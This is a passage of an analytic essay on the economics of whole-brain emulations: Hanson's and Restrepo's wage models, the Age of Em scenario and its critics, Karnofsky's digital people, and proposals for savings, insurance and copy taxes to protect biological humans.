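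The sudden switch comes from treating all human work as one job. In a second version, Hanson orders jobs by how much better people are at them than computers. Computers take the jobs where the human advantage is smallest, and the border between the two groups moves as computer prices fall. At any moment the human wage equals the computer's wage multiplied by the human advantage in the border job. If people are three times as productive in that job, they earn three times as much. Each time the computer's wage halves, the human advantage at the border must double just to keep human pay level. Human wages can therefore keep rising only if there are always more jobs with a larger human advantage, and that advantage grows fast enough as the border moves. If the advantage has a maximum, wages eventually fall nearly as fast as computer prices.

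Computers can still take over jobs quickly in this version. They could go from doing a quarter of job types to three-quarters in four years if computer prices keep halving, output per person grows by 22 per cent a year, and the human advantage in the job three-quarters of the way up the list is three times that in the job a quarter of the way up.

Hanson admits that he left out the creation of new kinds of jobs, which is how displaced workers have often found work. This omission is a serious gap for ordinary automation, but it matters less for emulations because they could learn a new job as well as a person could.

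### What a person is worth once machines can do everything essential

In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks what would set wages if computers could do any job given enough processing power. The paper is about AI, but its answer closely resembles Hanson's formula.

Restrepo divides work into two kinds. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or moving goods, has to expand if the economy is to keep growing. Supplementary work does not, and his examples include hospitality, crafts and possibly academic economics. For each kind of work ω, the amount done is

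X(ω) = L(ω) + Q(ω)/α(ω),

where *L* is the number of people doing it, *Q* is the computing power devoted to it and α (a different quantity from Hanson's exponent) is the computing power needed to match one person. As the total supply of computing power grows, the economy automates all bottleneck work, since leaving any of it entirely to a fixed number of humans would hold everything else back. If all work is of this kind, output becomes

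Y = A (Q + Σ CEU(s) H(s)).

Here *H(s)* is the number of people with skill *s*, *CEU(s)* is the computing power needed to replace one of them in the most demanding work they do, and *A* is the output from one unit of computing power. People and computers now simply add to each other, and a person's wage is

W(s) = A × CEU(s).

If replacing a nurse takes 50 units of computing power and each unit produces $800 a year, a nurse earns $40,000. If the supply of computing power then grows a thousandfold, output grows with it, but the nurse still earns $40,000. Supplementary work that people still do pays less than the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, because employers would use computers if it paid more. Labour's share of total income therefore shrinks towards zero, although no one's pay has to fall.

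If only an emulation could replace a worker, the cost of running it would cap that worker's wage. At tens of thousands of processors per mind, that cap would be far above almost any salary. Other AI that could do the same job with less hardware would lower the cap.

Hanson and Restrepo agree that a person ends up earning what it costs to replace them, but that cost keeps falling in Hanson's model and levels off in Restrepo's. The economist Philip Trammell explains why models of full automation can differ like this. A robot that could do a person's work with a kilowatt-hour of electricity might not push that person's wage down, he argues, because the electricity would become valuable and power plant owners could charge a lot for it. Perfect substitutes for human workers reliably lower wages only if there are decreasing returns to scale, meaning that doubling all the workers and equipment less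 than doubles output.

Without decreasing returns, wages could rise or fall. In one of Trammell's examples, they fall if robots become cheap relative to the equipment that workers use. If equipment's exponent in the production equation is one-third, an eightfold fall in the price of robots relative to equipment halves the wage. Hanson's model has both decreasing returns, because its exponents add up to only 0.77, and a price of computers that falls forever relative to other capital. In the long run of Restrepo's model, an extra unit of computing power always adds the same amount of output, and the computing power needed to replace a person stops falling. Hanson's definition of an emulation doesn't settle which model is right, so his conclusion about wages depends on economic assumptions as well as on copying.

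Restrepo also finds that if computing power is the scarce input, machines take over gradually and total wages rise along the way. If the missing piece is knowing how to automate the work, a discovery can suddenly cut some workers' pay. Emulation could be an extreme case of the second kind, because a working emulation would be able to do all of a person's tasks at once. This would happen in Sandberg's scenario where the neuroscience is worked out last, when computers are already cheap.

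### Comparative advantage and the human touch

Economists often answer fears about automation with the principle of comparative advantage. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain when each specialises in what it gives up least to produce and they trade. By this reasoning, humans should always have something worth trading with emulations.

Barnett accepts that humans would find work but denies that this implies anything about their pay. If the emulation that costs $3,510 a year works 3,000 hours, it costs $1.17 an hour. An employer would then have no reason to pay a human more than about 59 cents for an hour's work that the emulation could do in half an hour. The textbook case of trade between countries looks better for the less productive workers because the more productive country has a fixed number of workers, whose time is too valuable to spend on everything. But employers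 could copy emulations, so an emulation's time would cost only what it takes to run it.

Customers may want some things specifically from a human. Hanson considers this in a variation of his growth model. If people keep spending a steady share of all output on services that only humans can provide, human wages rise with total output even after machines do everything else. In his example, the exponent on human labour falls from 0.25 to 0.05 and the economy doubles every 27 months. The lower exponent would at first cut the human wage to a fifth of its earlier level, but growth would restore it within about six years and then raise it further. On Hanson's equations, a fairly modest preference for human service would be enough to overturn the prediction of starvation wages.

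Researchers disagree about how long that taste would last. Restrepo thinks enough computing power could make up for the missing human touch. He imagines a tireless AI therapist who is as good as the best in the world and knows the patient perfectly, and he doubts that anyone would insist on a human instead. In *Discussion*, a published comment on his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) respond that spectators pay to watch athletes because they want to see human struggle, which no amount of computing can replace.

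Sport is a convincing example but a small part of the economy. Emulations on subsistence pay could afford few human performers, so the buyers would have to be people with money. Hanson told io9 that human servants might become status symbols among the rich. Emulations would also compete for some of this work. An emulated comedian, unlike other AI, would remember a human childhood and might seem authentic enough to many audiences.

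### Refusals, minimum wages and limits on copying

Refusal to work for subsistence pay would hold wages up only if nearly everyone capable of learning the job refused, or if the willing few formed a cartel. Most people might find the idea of working as thousands of copies for such pay appalling and refuse, and Hanson agrees that few people today who would make productive emulations would accept it. But he argues, as in the example of the handful of lawyers, that a few are enough, and he expects low wages to select for people who accept them.

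A government could instead set a minimum wage, which would raise the pay of emulations who had jobs but wouldn't necessarily give those jobs to humans. If an employer must pay $15 an hour either way, a copy of an exceptionally good lawyer is still a better choice than an average human lawyer. Hanson also warned io9 that high minimum wages would put a place at a disadvantage against its rivals, and that employers would evade the rules by running hidden copies of themselves.

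Limiting the number of copies would work better, because it acts directly on the supply of labour. But the higher the limit kept wages, the more profitable cheating would be. If a limit held lawyers' pay at $50,000 a year and a copy cost $3,510, each illegal copy would earn its operator over $46,000 a year. *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds* (Hanson, 2012) concluded that only "very draconian intervention globally" could stop human wages from falling to the cost of competing machines.

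Limits on copying may be easier to enforce in the early years, while one emulation needs a data centre, because inspectors can find illegal copies by looking for data centres. Enforcement would become hard once hardware was cheap enough to hide, and copying would start to push wages below what a human needs at about the same time. Governments would therefore have some time to act, but they would have to keep the limits in place through a period when the limits seemed unnecessary.

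In 1994 Hanson preferred taxing emulations and copies to banning them, with the proceeds going to people who lost out. The payments would compensate displaced workers without restoring their wages. He noted that if each copy counts as a person, the tax would take from the poor to benefit the relatively rich.

### Land, energy and a separate human economy

Emulations need electricity, cooling and space for their hardware. If these ran short, running a copy would cost more, and the lowest wage an emulation could accept would rise. Scarcity might therefore seem to protect human pay.

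The trouble is that humans need land and energy too. Barnett adds land to the usual production equation:

Y = A L^a K^b W^c, with a + b + c = 1.

*W* is land, which nobody can make more of. Each time labour and capital both double, the wage is multiplied by 2^(−c). If *c* is 0.1, it falls by about 7 per cent. Labour and capital would have to double ten times, to about a thousand times their starting amounts, before the wage halved. Technology that raised output by a little over 7 per cent per doubling would offset the fall entirely. Trammell also considers the downward pressure from fixed land weak at present, because natural resources receive only a small share of income.

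But the same equation shows rents rising steeply. After those ten doublings, an acre costs 512 times as much to rent, while wages have halved. An emulation may need very little land, but a human needs enough to grow food on. Barnett imagines server farms driving up rents until a person's wage no longer buys enough to eat. He expects this only in the long run, since new technology may keep wages rising for many years after AGI arrives. But he argues that it can't do so forever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply output per unit of input by about 10^129, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He guesses that human wages have a one in three chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100.

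Restrepo concludes, more hopefully, that AGI could not push the sum of all wages below its earlier level, although particular workers could lose heavily. Suppose workers could move to a zone with no AGI, produce things as they did before, and earn at least their old wages. If they were earning less than that as a group in the wider economy, the move would raise total output, so an efficient market must already pay them at least that much. The same reasoning would apply to emulations.

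Restrepo's argument works only if labour and computing power are the only scarce inputs. He acknowledges that a human zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for any other limited resource. Thompson and colleagues give rare earth minerals as an example. They also object that his comparison starts from a world with no automation. Workers today benefit from partial automation, so full automation could leave them worse off even if they were paid more than people who had never had machines to help them. Restrepo argues that even if other resources are scarce, the total of wages and rents from land and those resources would still rise. That would protect a farmer who owned her fields, but a tenant who lived on wages could still lose.

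## What a society of emulations might look like

If pay falls to about what it costs to run an emulation, how emulations live will depend mostly on what is cheap for them. Hanson works out the consequences in The Age of Em, which covers subjects from cooling pipes to swearing. As in 1994, he assumes that emulations arrive well before other AI of human ability. People can copy emulations, erase them and change their speed, but nobody understands brains well enough to redesign them beyond a few tweaks. He also assumes competitive markets with light regulation. He describes the period after the upheaval, once everyone has adjusted, because he thinks settled behaviour is easier to predict.

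### Fast minds in hot cities

In a talk on the book, Hanson derives the typical emulation's speed from two limits. The upper limit comes from the speed of light. People react in about a tenth of a second, and in that time a signal can travel 15,000 kilometres and back, so two people almost anywhere on Earth can meet in virtual reality without noticing a delay. An emulation running 1,000 times faster would notice a delay from anyone more than 15 kilometres away, so emulations that want to run fast have to live close together.

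The lower limit on speed comes from the pace of economic change. If the economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects, the job of an emulation running at human speed would change greatly soon after it finished training. At 1,000 times human speed, a month feels like 83 years, which leaves time for a long career. Hanson's best guess of a thousandfold speed balances the two limits, so it depends on his growth forecast. If the economy still doubled every 15 years or so, an emulation running at human speed could keep up as well as workers do today.

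Emulations would gain from living in cities for the same reasons people do. Traffic limits the size of human cities, but emulations can meet without moving their hardware, so Hanson expects most of them to crowd into a few enormous cities. Packing that much hardware together would produce a lot of heat. He estimates that cooling pipes would fill about half of a city's volume. The pipes might bring in slush and carry out nearly boiling water, with the hardware running as hot as the water. Emulations would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting hardware, so a site with cheap power and plenty of cold water would have a large advantage.

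Emulations would rarely see their physical surroundings. A virtual sea view takes very little data, so even a very poor emulation could have a beautiful home, a beautiful body and no hunger or disease. Most would work in virtual offices, which would be plainer than their homes to avoid distraction. Hanson estimates that desk jobs make up perhaps 80 per cent of jobs today. For other jobs, emulations would borrow robot bodies and return them after each shift. An emulation running at 1,000 times human speed would need a body about two millimetres tall for it to feel natural, because small limbs can respond faster than large ones.

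Employers would want copies of the best worker, so Hanson expects most emulations to descend from a few hundred people, each about as exceptional as an Olympic champion or a head of state. In the book he puts the number of clans earning most wages at 1,000. Members of a clan would trust one another more than family members do, and would borrow, bargain with employers and take part in politics as a group. With so few originals, an emulation would already have met some version of nearly everyone it dealt with.

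### One worker's day

Suppose the emulated contract lawyer from the wage argument is called Ann, like everyone else in her clan. She runs at 1,000 times human speed, so her day, including sleep, takes 86 seconds of calendar time. She wakes in a virtual flat, reaches the office without travelling and expects to work for about twelve hours.

Ann's first task is to check a lease for hidden charges. While she is still fresh, she makes a copy of herself to do it. Hanson calls a short-lived copy like this a "spur". The copy has all of Ann's memories, including her decision to make a copy. It spends a subjective hour reading the lease, which takes under four seconds of calendar time, and sends Ann a note. The firm then either deletes the copy or lets it retire at a much slower speed. Ann reads the note but will never remember reading the lease.

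Using short-lived copies saves money because they never need an evening off or a night's sleep. An emulation that works 12 hours a day and rests for the other 12 uses 24 hours of hardware time, while a copy that lasts only for the working day uses 12. Hanson puts the saving at a factor of two or three. Whatever such a copy learns is lost when it ends, but he still expects these copies, which he calls spurs, to do most of the work.

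Whether the copy would object to ending is a harder question. Hanson compares its position to that of someone who takes a drug at a party and knows they will remember nothing the next day. That person could panic about dying at midnight, or think of the evening as a part of their life that they will forget. He predicts that emulations will take the second view, because people who can't take it will be less useful and employers will copy them less. He doesn't claim that this view is philosophically correct, and if it is wrong, the most common kind of worker in this world dies at the end of each shift.

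In the afternoon, a client asks Ann to accept a strange clause for reasons he can't disclose. They each put a copy of themselves into a sealed computer, where the client's copy explains the reasons to Ann's. The computer outputs only a yes or no from Ann's copy. Ann can trust the answer without learning the secret, because it comes from someone who was her a moment ago.

Ann's memories may give her a misleading picture of her life. Hanson describes a plumber who makes 1,000 copies of himself each day. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The plumber remembers years of working two hours a day, but all the copies together work 2,000 hours a day and have about 14 waking hours of leisure.

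Older Anns have already done her job, so she can see in detail how her career and even her marriage are likely to turn out. Hanson thinks minds, like old software, become less flexible as they adapt to particular work. Younger Anns will eventually do the job better, and she will have to retire after perhaps a subjective century, which takes about five weeks at her speed. The book's estimate is a few subjective centuries.

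Retirement is cheap because the cost of running an emulation is roughly proportional to its speed. If Ann slows to human speed, running her costs a thousandth of what it did when she worked. But if the emulation era lasts two calendar years, she will experience no more than two years of retirement before it ends. Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts, who are all around but have little influence and are obsessed with the past.

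### An economy that doubles in weeks

Hanson bases his growth forecast partly on history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted a curve to estimates of world output over the last two million years. He treated history as a series of economies, each growing at its own steady rate, and combined an old economy *x* with a new one *y* as

(xᵃ + yᵃ)^(1/a).

When *a* is 1, the two add up. A higher value makes the change between them more sudden, and a value near zero makes it very gradual. His preferred fit has three periods.

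| Period | Output doubles every | Speed-up over the period before | Doublings during the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold | more than 9.2 |

The first speed-up is measured relative to the growth of animal brains before hunting. The doubling time for industry is shorter than the actual figure of about 15 years because, in this model, the change from farming to industry is still under way. If the next jump is as large as one of the previous three, the economy will then double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

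That narrow range is misleading, because Hanson also fitted a model that adds four exponentials together, and it fits almost as well as his favourite, with an average error of 1.8 per cent against 1.7 per cent. The same reasoning applied to that model gives a doubling time of about three weeks, five weeks, one year or four years. In the abstract of the later version, *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000), Hanson claimed only that the data "weakly" suggest a new period of very fast growth.

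Recent history fits the preferred model badly. *Hyperbolic growth*, a post that describes the same history as a series of shrinking doubling times, lists 15 years for the doubling that ended in 1975, 20 for the next and more than 20 since. An economy on its way to doubling every six years should have been speeding up. The slowdown weakens the case for treating the curve as a law, but it doesn't rule out another jump. Starting from a doubling time of 20 years instead of 6.3 only changes the forecast to about four to seven weeks.

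Hanson also has an argument that doesn't depend on the curve. Factories can already make machines quickly, but extra machines are of limited use without extra people to work with them, and people take decades to grow up. If factories could make workers too, the whole economy could grow about as fast as factories can reproduce themselves. He estimates that this reproduction would take weeks, based on how long factories now take to produce their own mass. He doesn't think fast minds alone would speed up growth much, because one emulation at 1,000 times human speed costs about as much to run as 1,000 at human speed.

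He bases his estimate of the era's length on the last column of the table. In *The Great Cycle Rule*, on Overcoming Bias, he notes that each period went through a similar number of doublings before the next began. At one doubling a month, nine doublings would take nine months, and 16, roughly the number for animal brains, would take 16 months. He therefore guesses that the era would last a year or two, which a typical emulation would experience as one or two thousand years. But if each doubling took four years, nine would take 36 years, and humans would have to live beside the emulations for a generation.

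Caplan calls monthly doubling the "single craziest claim" in the book. In Econlib he predicts that the world economy will never double even in a year, whatever happens with AI. He thinks zoning alone could prevent it, and scarce resources and locations would also hold it back. In Bet On It he gives emulations a 1 per cent chance of arriving within a century, and calls one in a million a generous estimate of the chance that they would then make the economy double monthly. He predicts that at least 95 per cent of economists who study growth empirically would agree with him.

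Hanson replies that the same objection could have been made before farming or industry, and both times the growth rate rose more than fiftyfold in less time than the economy had previously taken to double. He accepts that regulation and other obstacles may delay the start of the era, but asks whether they would last forever when removing them might let one city or nation dominate the world. Caplan answers that monthly doubling would require overcoming an accelerating series of obstacles, not just a few at the start.

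Energy use illustrates his point. Twelve doublings in a year would make the economy 4,096 times larger. The world now uses roughly 20 terawatts, so if energy use grew in step with output, it would reach about 80,000 terawatts, nearly half the sunlight that reaches the Earth. Hanson expects emulation hardware to use far less energy than a brain does for the same thinking, but efficiency would have to improve extraordinarily fast to keep up with two years of such growth.

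In *Information Technology and the Future of Economic Growth*, Nordhaus (2015) found that whether computing can set off explosive growth depends mainly on how well it replaces other inputs, and his tests suggested that no such explosion was near. Those tests can't settle this dispute, because a cheap emulation would replace labour much better than anything in his data. Caplan's one-in-a-million estimate is too confident, given two earlier jumps in growth and a clear reason why copyable workers would cause a third. But there is little evidence for a doubling time of a month rather than a year or several years, and Hanson's estimates of typical speed and the length of the era both depend on it.

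### What biological humans would see

In Hanson's scenario, biological humans keep most of the Earth, because emulations would want only a few small, dense parts of it. Humans would live elsewhere, supported by their investments. Emulations also wouldn't compete with them for other planets, because when the economy doubles every month, a year-long trip to Mars costs too much in lost growth to be worthwhile.

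From outside, an emulation city would be a mass of hardware, pipes and factories. Hanson expects its physical surfaces to look harsh and functional, since the emulations spend their money on their virtual surroundings. The buildings would be modular and short-lived, with no need for kitchens, toilets or hospital wards. Engineers would control temperature, dust and humidity to suit computers, and the hottest areas would scald a human who walked in.

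Humans would meet emulations mainly through screens or robot bodies, and the emulations they met would not be typical. Emulations whose jobs involved dealing with humans would run at human speed. Typical emulations would run about a thousand times faster, and few would chat with humans for pleasure, because a one-second pause in the conversation would feel like 17 minutes.

Human schedules would be just as unsuitable. At a thousandfold speed, a trial that lasted a week for the emulations would take ten minutes of human time, leaving little chance for a human witness to take part. A 30-day deadline for an appeal would seem like 82 years to the emulations, so their courts would be unlikely to keep it. A four-year presidential term would outlast the whole era. Schools would change as well, because employers could train one emulation and copy it. Hanson expects emulated children to be rare and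 treated somewhat like celebrities.

Hanson expects emulations to settle at a few common speeds, each about eight times the next, with faster groups also having higher status. Biological humans can't buy faster brains, so even the richest would think at the pace of retired emulations. Emulations may not want the countryside, but they would have less reason to protect it, since they could survive without nature.

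Caplan estimates that only about 2 per cent of the book deals with biological humans, so the picture above is partly calculated from Hanson's speeds for emulations. Parts of it would change if emulations ran slower, and human-speed courts and offices would be more practical if the economy doubled every few years.

### Predicting with today's social science

Hanson wants to describe what would happen "if we did the least to avoid it". He assumes that no one is in charge and applies standard results from economics, psychology and other fields to one topic after another, moving on when a topic gets too complicated. In Fitch's interview, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he compares this method to economic history, which also uses theory to fill gaps in the evidence. He chooses some assumptions because they are likely and others because they keep the analysis simple. He assumes light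 regulation at least partly for simplicity, so someone who expects governments to control copying is rejecting one of his assumptions rather than finding a mistake in his reasoning.

Hanson predicts that emulations will be more religious than humans, because religious people are somewhat more productive on average and employers will copy the most productive people. Even a weak correlation can matter when selection is this extreme. Suppose the correlation is only 0.1 and employers pick the 1,000 most productive of 10 billion people. If both traits follow a bell curve, those 1,000 would on average be more religious than about 70 per cent of the population. But this assumes that the correlation holds for the most productive person in ten million, and in an economy where nobody goes hungry or gets ill. Hanson calls such predictions weak.

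Hanson also predicts that poverty will bring back the values of farming societies, including stronger religion and less democracy. He thinks people grew more liberal in recent centuries because wealth freed them from social pressure, and that emulations on near-subsistence pay will lose that freedom. Richard Jones, a physicist, objects that we know little about the values of the foragers who came before farming, since few such societies survived to be studied and anthropologists had their own biases. He also doubts that an evolved brain can be separated into software and hardware as emulation requires. In *Age of Em Criticism*, Hanson replies that Jones apparently trusts only physics to hold outside familiar conditions, and that he would rather rely on the experts in each field. This is a fair defence of using economics at all, but it is less convincing for the claim about values, which Hanson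 admitted to Fitch was "certainly questionable".

Peter McCluskey, an investor who reviewed the book favourably in Bayesian Investor's *Book review*, most doubted its assumptions that emulations will live through many subjective centuries before anyone builds human-level AI from scratch, and that they will stay hard to re-engineer for all that time. Progress in AI since 2016 has made the first assumption look much weaker. At the time, Hanson expected AI to be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrived. McCluskey also found it odd that Hanson gives democracy less than twice as much space as swearing, and complained that the book doesn't make clear whether wages would be 1 per cent or 50 per cent above subsistence. A reply under the review, apparently from Hanson, guessed 10 per cent.

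Caplan thinks at least 90 per cent of the book's details are wrong if he is right that emulations would be docile and robot-like. Hanson challenged him to check five random pages. According to Overcoming Bias, Caplan judged them 80 per cent wrong, while Hanson counted 63 per cent from the same list of objections and attributed half of that to Caplan's view that emulations would be robot-like.

According to Fitch, Hanson puts the odds of his forecast being completely accurate at less than one in a thousand. A forecast with many parts can still be mostly right. If Hanson had made 100 independent predictions, each 90 per cent likely to be right, the chance of all of them being right would be less than one in 30,000, but he could expect about 90 to succeed. His predictions aren't independent, however. If Caplan is right about docility, or if AI comes first, a large share of them fail together.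 The physical and economic predictions, such as large cities, cheap virtual comforts and training shared among copies, are the most likely to hold if the assumptions change, because they follow from the costs of copying and computing.

### Karnofsky's digital people

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, drew much of the inspiration for *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021) from Hanson's book. He found the book too specific, though, and doubts that a real world of emulations would have much in common with the one it describes. He writes about "digital people", who might be emulations or other software minds with moral value, and assumes that they are conscious and have human rights. If those rights were protected, they could live without disease, violence or material need apart from computing power. Someone curious about meditation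 could have a copy try it for several years and see how the copy turned out. But whoever controlled a virtual world would have almost unlimited power over the digital people in it if their rights were not protected.

Cold Takes' *Digital People FAQ* sketches a transition in which lawmakers have prepared for digital people. In this scenario, each new digital person must have a prepaid contract with a server company, guaranteeing their existence until at least 100 years after the birth of the person scanned. Server owners can't change anyone's surroundings without consent, and must stop running anyone who asks to be stopped. Digital people may copy themselves only if the copy has similar guarantees, and copies owe nothing to their creators.

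These rules would make it much more expensive for Ann to copy herself for short tasks. At the invented price used earlier, $3,000 a year to run an emulation, a two-hour copy costs about 70 cents. If the original Ann was 40 when she was scanned, Karnofsky's rule would require a 60-year contract costing $180,000. Letting the copy retire at 1 per cent of normal speed would cut that to about $1,800, but this is still far too much to pay for reading a lease, so most of Hanson's spurs would never be created.

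The rule that copies owe their creators nothing might matter even more. In the wage argument, copying spreads quickly because investors can lend a copy its start-up costs and take repayment from its earnings. Investors who can't collect repayment have little reason to lend. A copy with 60 years of computing already paid for could also turn down a bad job. But a lender who wasn't legally the creator might get around the rule, and one country with looser laws could attract the business. Karnofsky says he made his sketch somewhat optimistic, and he doesn't offer it as a forecast. He also says that a world where server owners could run anyone they liked could become dystopian very quickly.

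In Hanson's scenario, the era of emulations gives way to something unknown after a year or two. Karnofsky thinks a digital society could last far longer than any human one, because its members needn't age and its designers could program the environment to undo certain changes, such as a new ruler or the loss of a basic right. Such programming could keep a dictator in power permanently or protect a free society from dictatorship.

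Even good laws for digital people would not restore biological humans to a central place in society. Karnofsky expects digital people to become the dominant political and military powers because of their numbers and speed. He thinks that if relations stay friendly, humans could have medicine good enough to stop ageing, but digital people would probably decide what human lives were like.

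## Whether owning wealth would protect biological humans

If biological humans couldn't earn wages and were vastly outnumbered by emulations, they would have to live on what they owned. Hanson thinks they could do so comfortably. In a passage of The Age of Em that Caplan quotes in Econlib, Hanson points out that humans will at first own everything the emulation economy grows from. As a group they could keep land, shares, bonds and patents, and he calls it "a reasonable hope" that they "become the retirees of this new world".

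The retirees' income would come largely from what emulations pay for hardware, power and space. In the wage example, an emulation earned $3,510 a year and spent $3,000 on running itself. Part of that $3,000 goes to the owners of the processors, the power plant and the land they stand on. A human can therefore do well in an economy where every worker is poor, provided she owns some of what the workers rent. Humans could also earn interest by lending emulations the money to make copies.

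This protection does not help someone who owns nothing when emulations arrive. It also fails if emulations can refuse to repay their loans, or if governments and courts stop recognising human property.

### What savings would be worth

If the economy doubles every month, as Hanson expects, and investments keep pace with it, $1,000 grows to about $4.1 million in a year. Someone who starts with no wealth gains nothing from this growth and also loses her wages.

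Savers also have to cover their living expenses in the meantime. If a person spends $1,000 at the start of each month and the rest then doubles, small differences in starting savings soon become enormous.

| Starting savings | After 1 month | After 4 months | After 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,900 | $1,800 | $400 | nothing |
| $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| $3,000 | $4,000 | $18,000 | $4.1 million |

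If the economy doubles every month, anyone who starts with less than $2,000 runs out of money. Slower growth raises that threshold to about $18,000 if the economy doubles every year, $70,000 if it doubles every four years, and $260,000 if it doubles every 15 years, which is roughly today's rate. There is little evidence for monthly doubling, so a cautious person would aim for one of the higher figures. Emulations might also drive up rents, which would raise the threshold for anyone who didn't own a home.

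Most people's largest asset is their ability to work, which emulations would make less valuable. In 1994 Hanson suggested that people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. For example, a young nurse might sell a tenth of her future wages for a $60,000 stake in a global fund. If emulations took her job the following year, she would keep her stake, and the buyer would receive very little. Buyers would offer less as emulations came closer, so people would have to make the trade early.

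Hanson saw several ways this could go wrong. Tax laws discourage diversification by encouraging people to put most of their money into a house. People who could diversify might not bother, and then demand that politicians fix the mistake. But he thought that if nearly everyone held a similar mix of assets, including shares in firms that lend to uploads, most people who never uploaded would get richer without working.

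Lenders would need a way to make copies repay. Hanson suggested that lenders refuse to lend to any emulation if another member of its copy clan had deliberately defaulted, or that they lend to the clan as a whole. The law would have to permit such collective responsibility. Karnofsky's proposed rule that copies owe nothing to their creators would protect emulations, but it would also make this lending harder and could therefore reduce what human retirees earn.

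### Insurance against losing every job at once

Ordinary insurance works because most customers don't claim in any one year. If machines took most jobs, nearly everyone would claim at once and the insurer would go bankrupt. In Overcoming Bias, Hanson proposes avoiding this problem by setting the money aside in advance.

The scheme starts with a precise definition of the event, *E*. His example is a fall in the labour force participation rate from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent in under ten years, before a set date. A financial firm then takes units of a fund, *A*, that should keep its value either way, such as a global index of shares, bonds and property. It splits each unit into two certificates. One turns into the whole unit if the event happens by the date, and the other turns into the whole unit if it doesn't. Exactly one of them will pay out, so their prices should add up to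 the price of the unit:

p(A) = p(A if E) + p(A if not E).

Suppose a unit of the fund costs $100 and the certificate that pays when jobs disappear costs $5. A worker who spends $500 on these certificates will own $10,000 of the fund if jobs disappear and will lose her $500 if they don't. An investor pays $95 for the other certificate and gets a $100 unit if people keep their jobs. As the certificates' date approaches, workers switch to ones with later dates. If mass job losses start to look likely, the workers' certificates rise in price, and people who lose their jobs early can sell them to live on. The prices would also provide a running estimate of when machines might take most jobs.

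Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1 per cent annual risk of losing it would cost about $300 a year. The policy would pay out roughly one year's wages. On the assumptions behind the table, $30,000 would be plenty if the economy doubled every month, but would last a little over three years if it doubled every four years. Insuring for $70,000 would solve that problem for about $700 a year, which many workers in rich countries could afford but most workers in poor countries could not.

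Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, objected that insurance won't help much if mass unemployment transforms society for the worse. Hanson replied that society will deteriorate less if more people have insurance. That is a reasonable answer to the threat of riots by destitute people, but the certificates are property, so they can't insure anyone against a government that confiscates property.

The plan also needs changes to financial regulations, which may forbid selling such certificates to ordinary workers. Hanson says he knows many people who worry about AI but has yet to persuade any of them to pursue the plan. He told Klein (2016), in *Q&A With Robin Hanson*, that the change to an emulation economy could take as little as five years once it began, so people should prepare without waiting for clear signs.

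### Taxing copies

People who bought no insurance would need tax-funded help. In 1994, Hanson's first choice was diversification and his second was a tax on uploads and copies. He expected the tax to slow the growth of total wealth, but thought wealth would still grow faster than in a world without uploads.

The tax could be low if there were many emulations. With 1,000 emulations for every human, a 1 per cent tax on an annual wage of $3,510 would provide each human with about $35,000 a year. Emulations earning the lowest wage they can accept couldn't pay even this tax, so employers would have to raise wages slightly and would run slightly fewer copies.

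Collecting the money in one place and spending it in another would be much harder. In Hanson's scenario, emulations crowd into a few cities, so most countries would have none to tax. In his insurance post, he warns that plans to tax some local citizens to support others can fail badly for this kind of reason, and he recommends global assets instead. He also doubts that governments would identify the losers correctly, since they have often missed deals that would have made everyone better off.

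### The debate with James Hughes

The bioethicist James Hughes thought Hanson gave far too small a role to welfare and democracy. In his 2004 book *Citizen Cyborg*, he called the scenario in the 1994 paper a "dismal, elitist utopia". Hanson objected on a mailing list in 2006, and the two published the exchange that followed as *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007).

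Hughes said that most people had little confidence they would be better off once machines made human labour almost worthless. He owned mutual funds and still felt that "unaccountable elites" were deciding his future. He wanted a guaranteed basic income, which would be more universal than share ownership. If the economy started doubling every couple of weeks, he wanted governments to slow it down. He would limit the copying of emulations because he thought only people who already exist have rights. He suggested protecting working emulations with laws like those for human workers, such as a rule that emulations spend at least 30 per cent of their processing time on their own enrichment.

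Hanson answered that his paper was mainly a forecast, though it had endorsed one kind of redistribution, the tax on copies. He said economists usually begin with a lightly regulated case and then consider what regulation would change. He was open to more redistribution but wanted to know who would pay and who would receive. Hughes replied that redistribution from rich to poor would be fine.

That reply is harder to apply than it sounds. For example, a human might have an income of $10,000 and living costs of $12,000, while one emulation in a clan of a million copies earns $3,510 and needs $3,000.

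| How to measure poverty | The human | The emulation | Who is poorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income per head | $10,000 | $3,510 | The emulation |
| Income as a share of living costs | 83% | 117% | The human |
| Income of everyone descended from one original | $10,000 | $3.5 billion | The human |

A tax that looks generous when an emulation's copies are counted together may take from the poor when each copy is counted separately. Hanson leaned towards counting copies separately, because they would soon diverge. He also thought people who might exist should count morally, so preventing vast numbers of emulations in order to raise wages would do serious harm. He thought humans' higher living costs gave them a much weaker claim to help if they had refused the chance to become emulations.

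Hughes partly agreed with that last point. He compared it to disability, and thought someone who refused an available cure would have a weaker claim to special accommodation. But he disliked describing everyone who stayed biological as undeserving. A government run by emulations could use this argument to cut the pensions of retirees who relied on public support.

Hanson was right that a redistribution policy needs a way of counting people. But that doesn't resolve Hughes's underlying worry, because a shareholder can be rich on all three measures and still have no say in whether she stays rich.

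Hanson and Hughes ended up fairly close on enforcement, and both accepted that wage laws for emulations would require global governance. Hanson described a man who needs 10,000 workers in a world where hardware costs $1 a year per emulation and the legal wage is $100 a year. He can pay $1 million in wages, or secretly run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000, and his copies won't report him. To stop him, inspectors might have to check every computer in the world that could run an emulation efficiently. Hughes hoped that better technology would make this monitoring cheap and that voters could then decide how much of it they wanted.

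### Why the young don't rob the old

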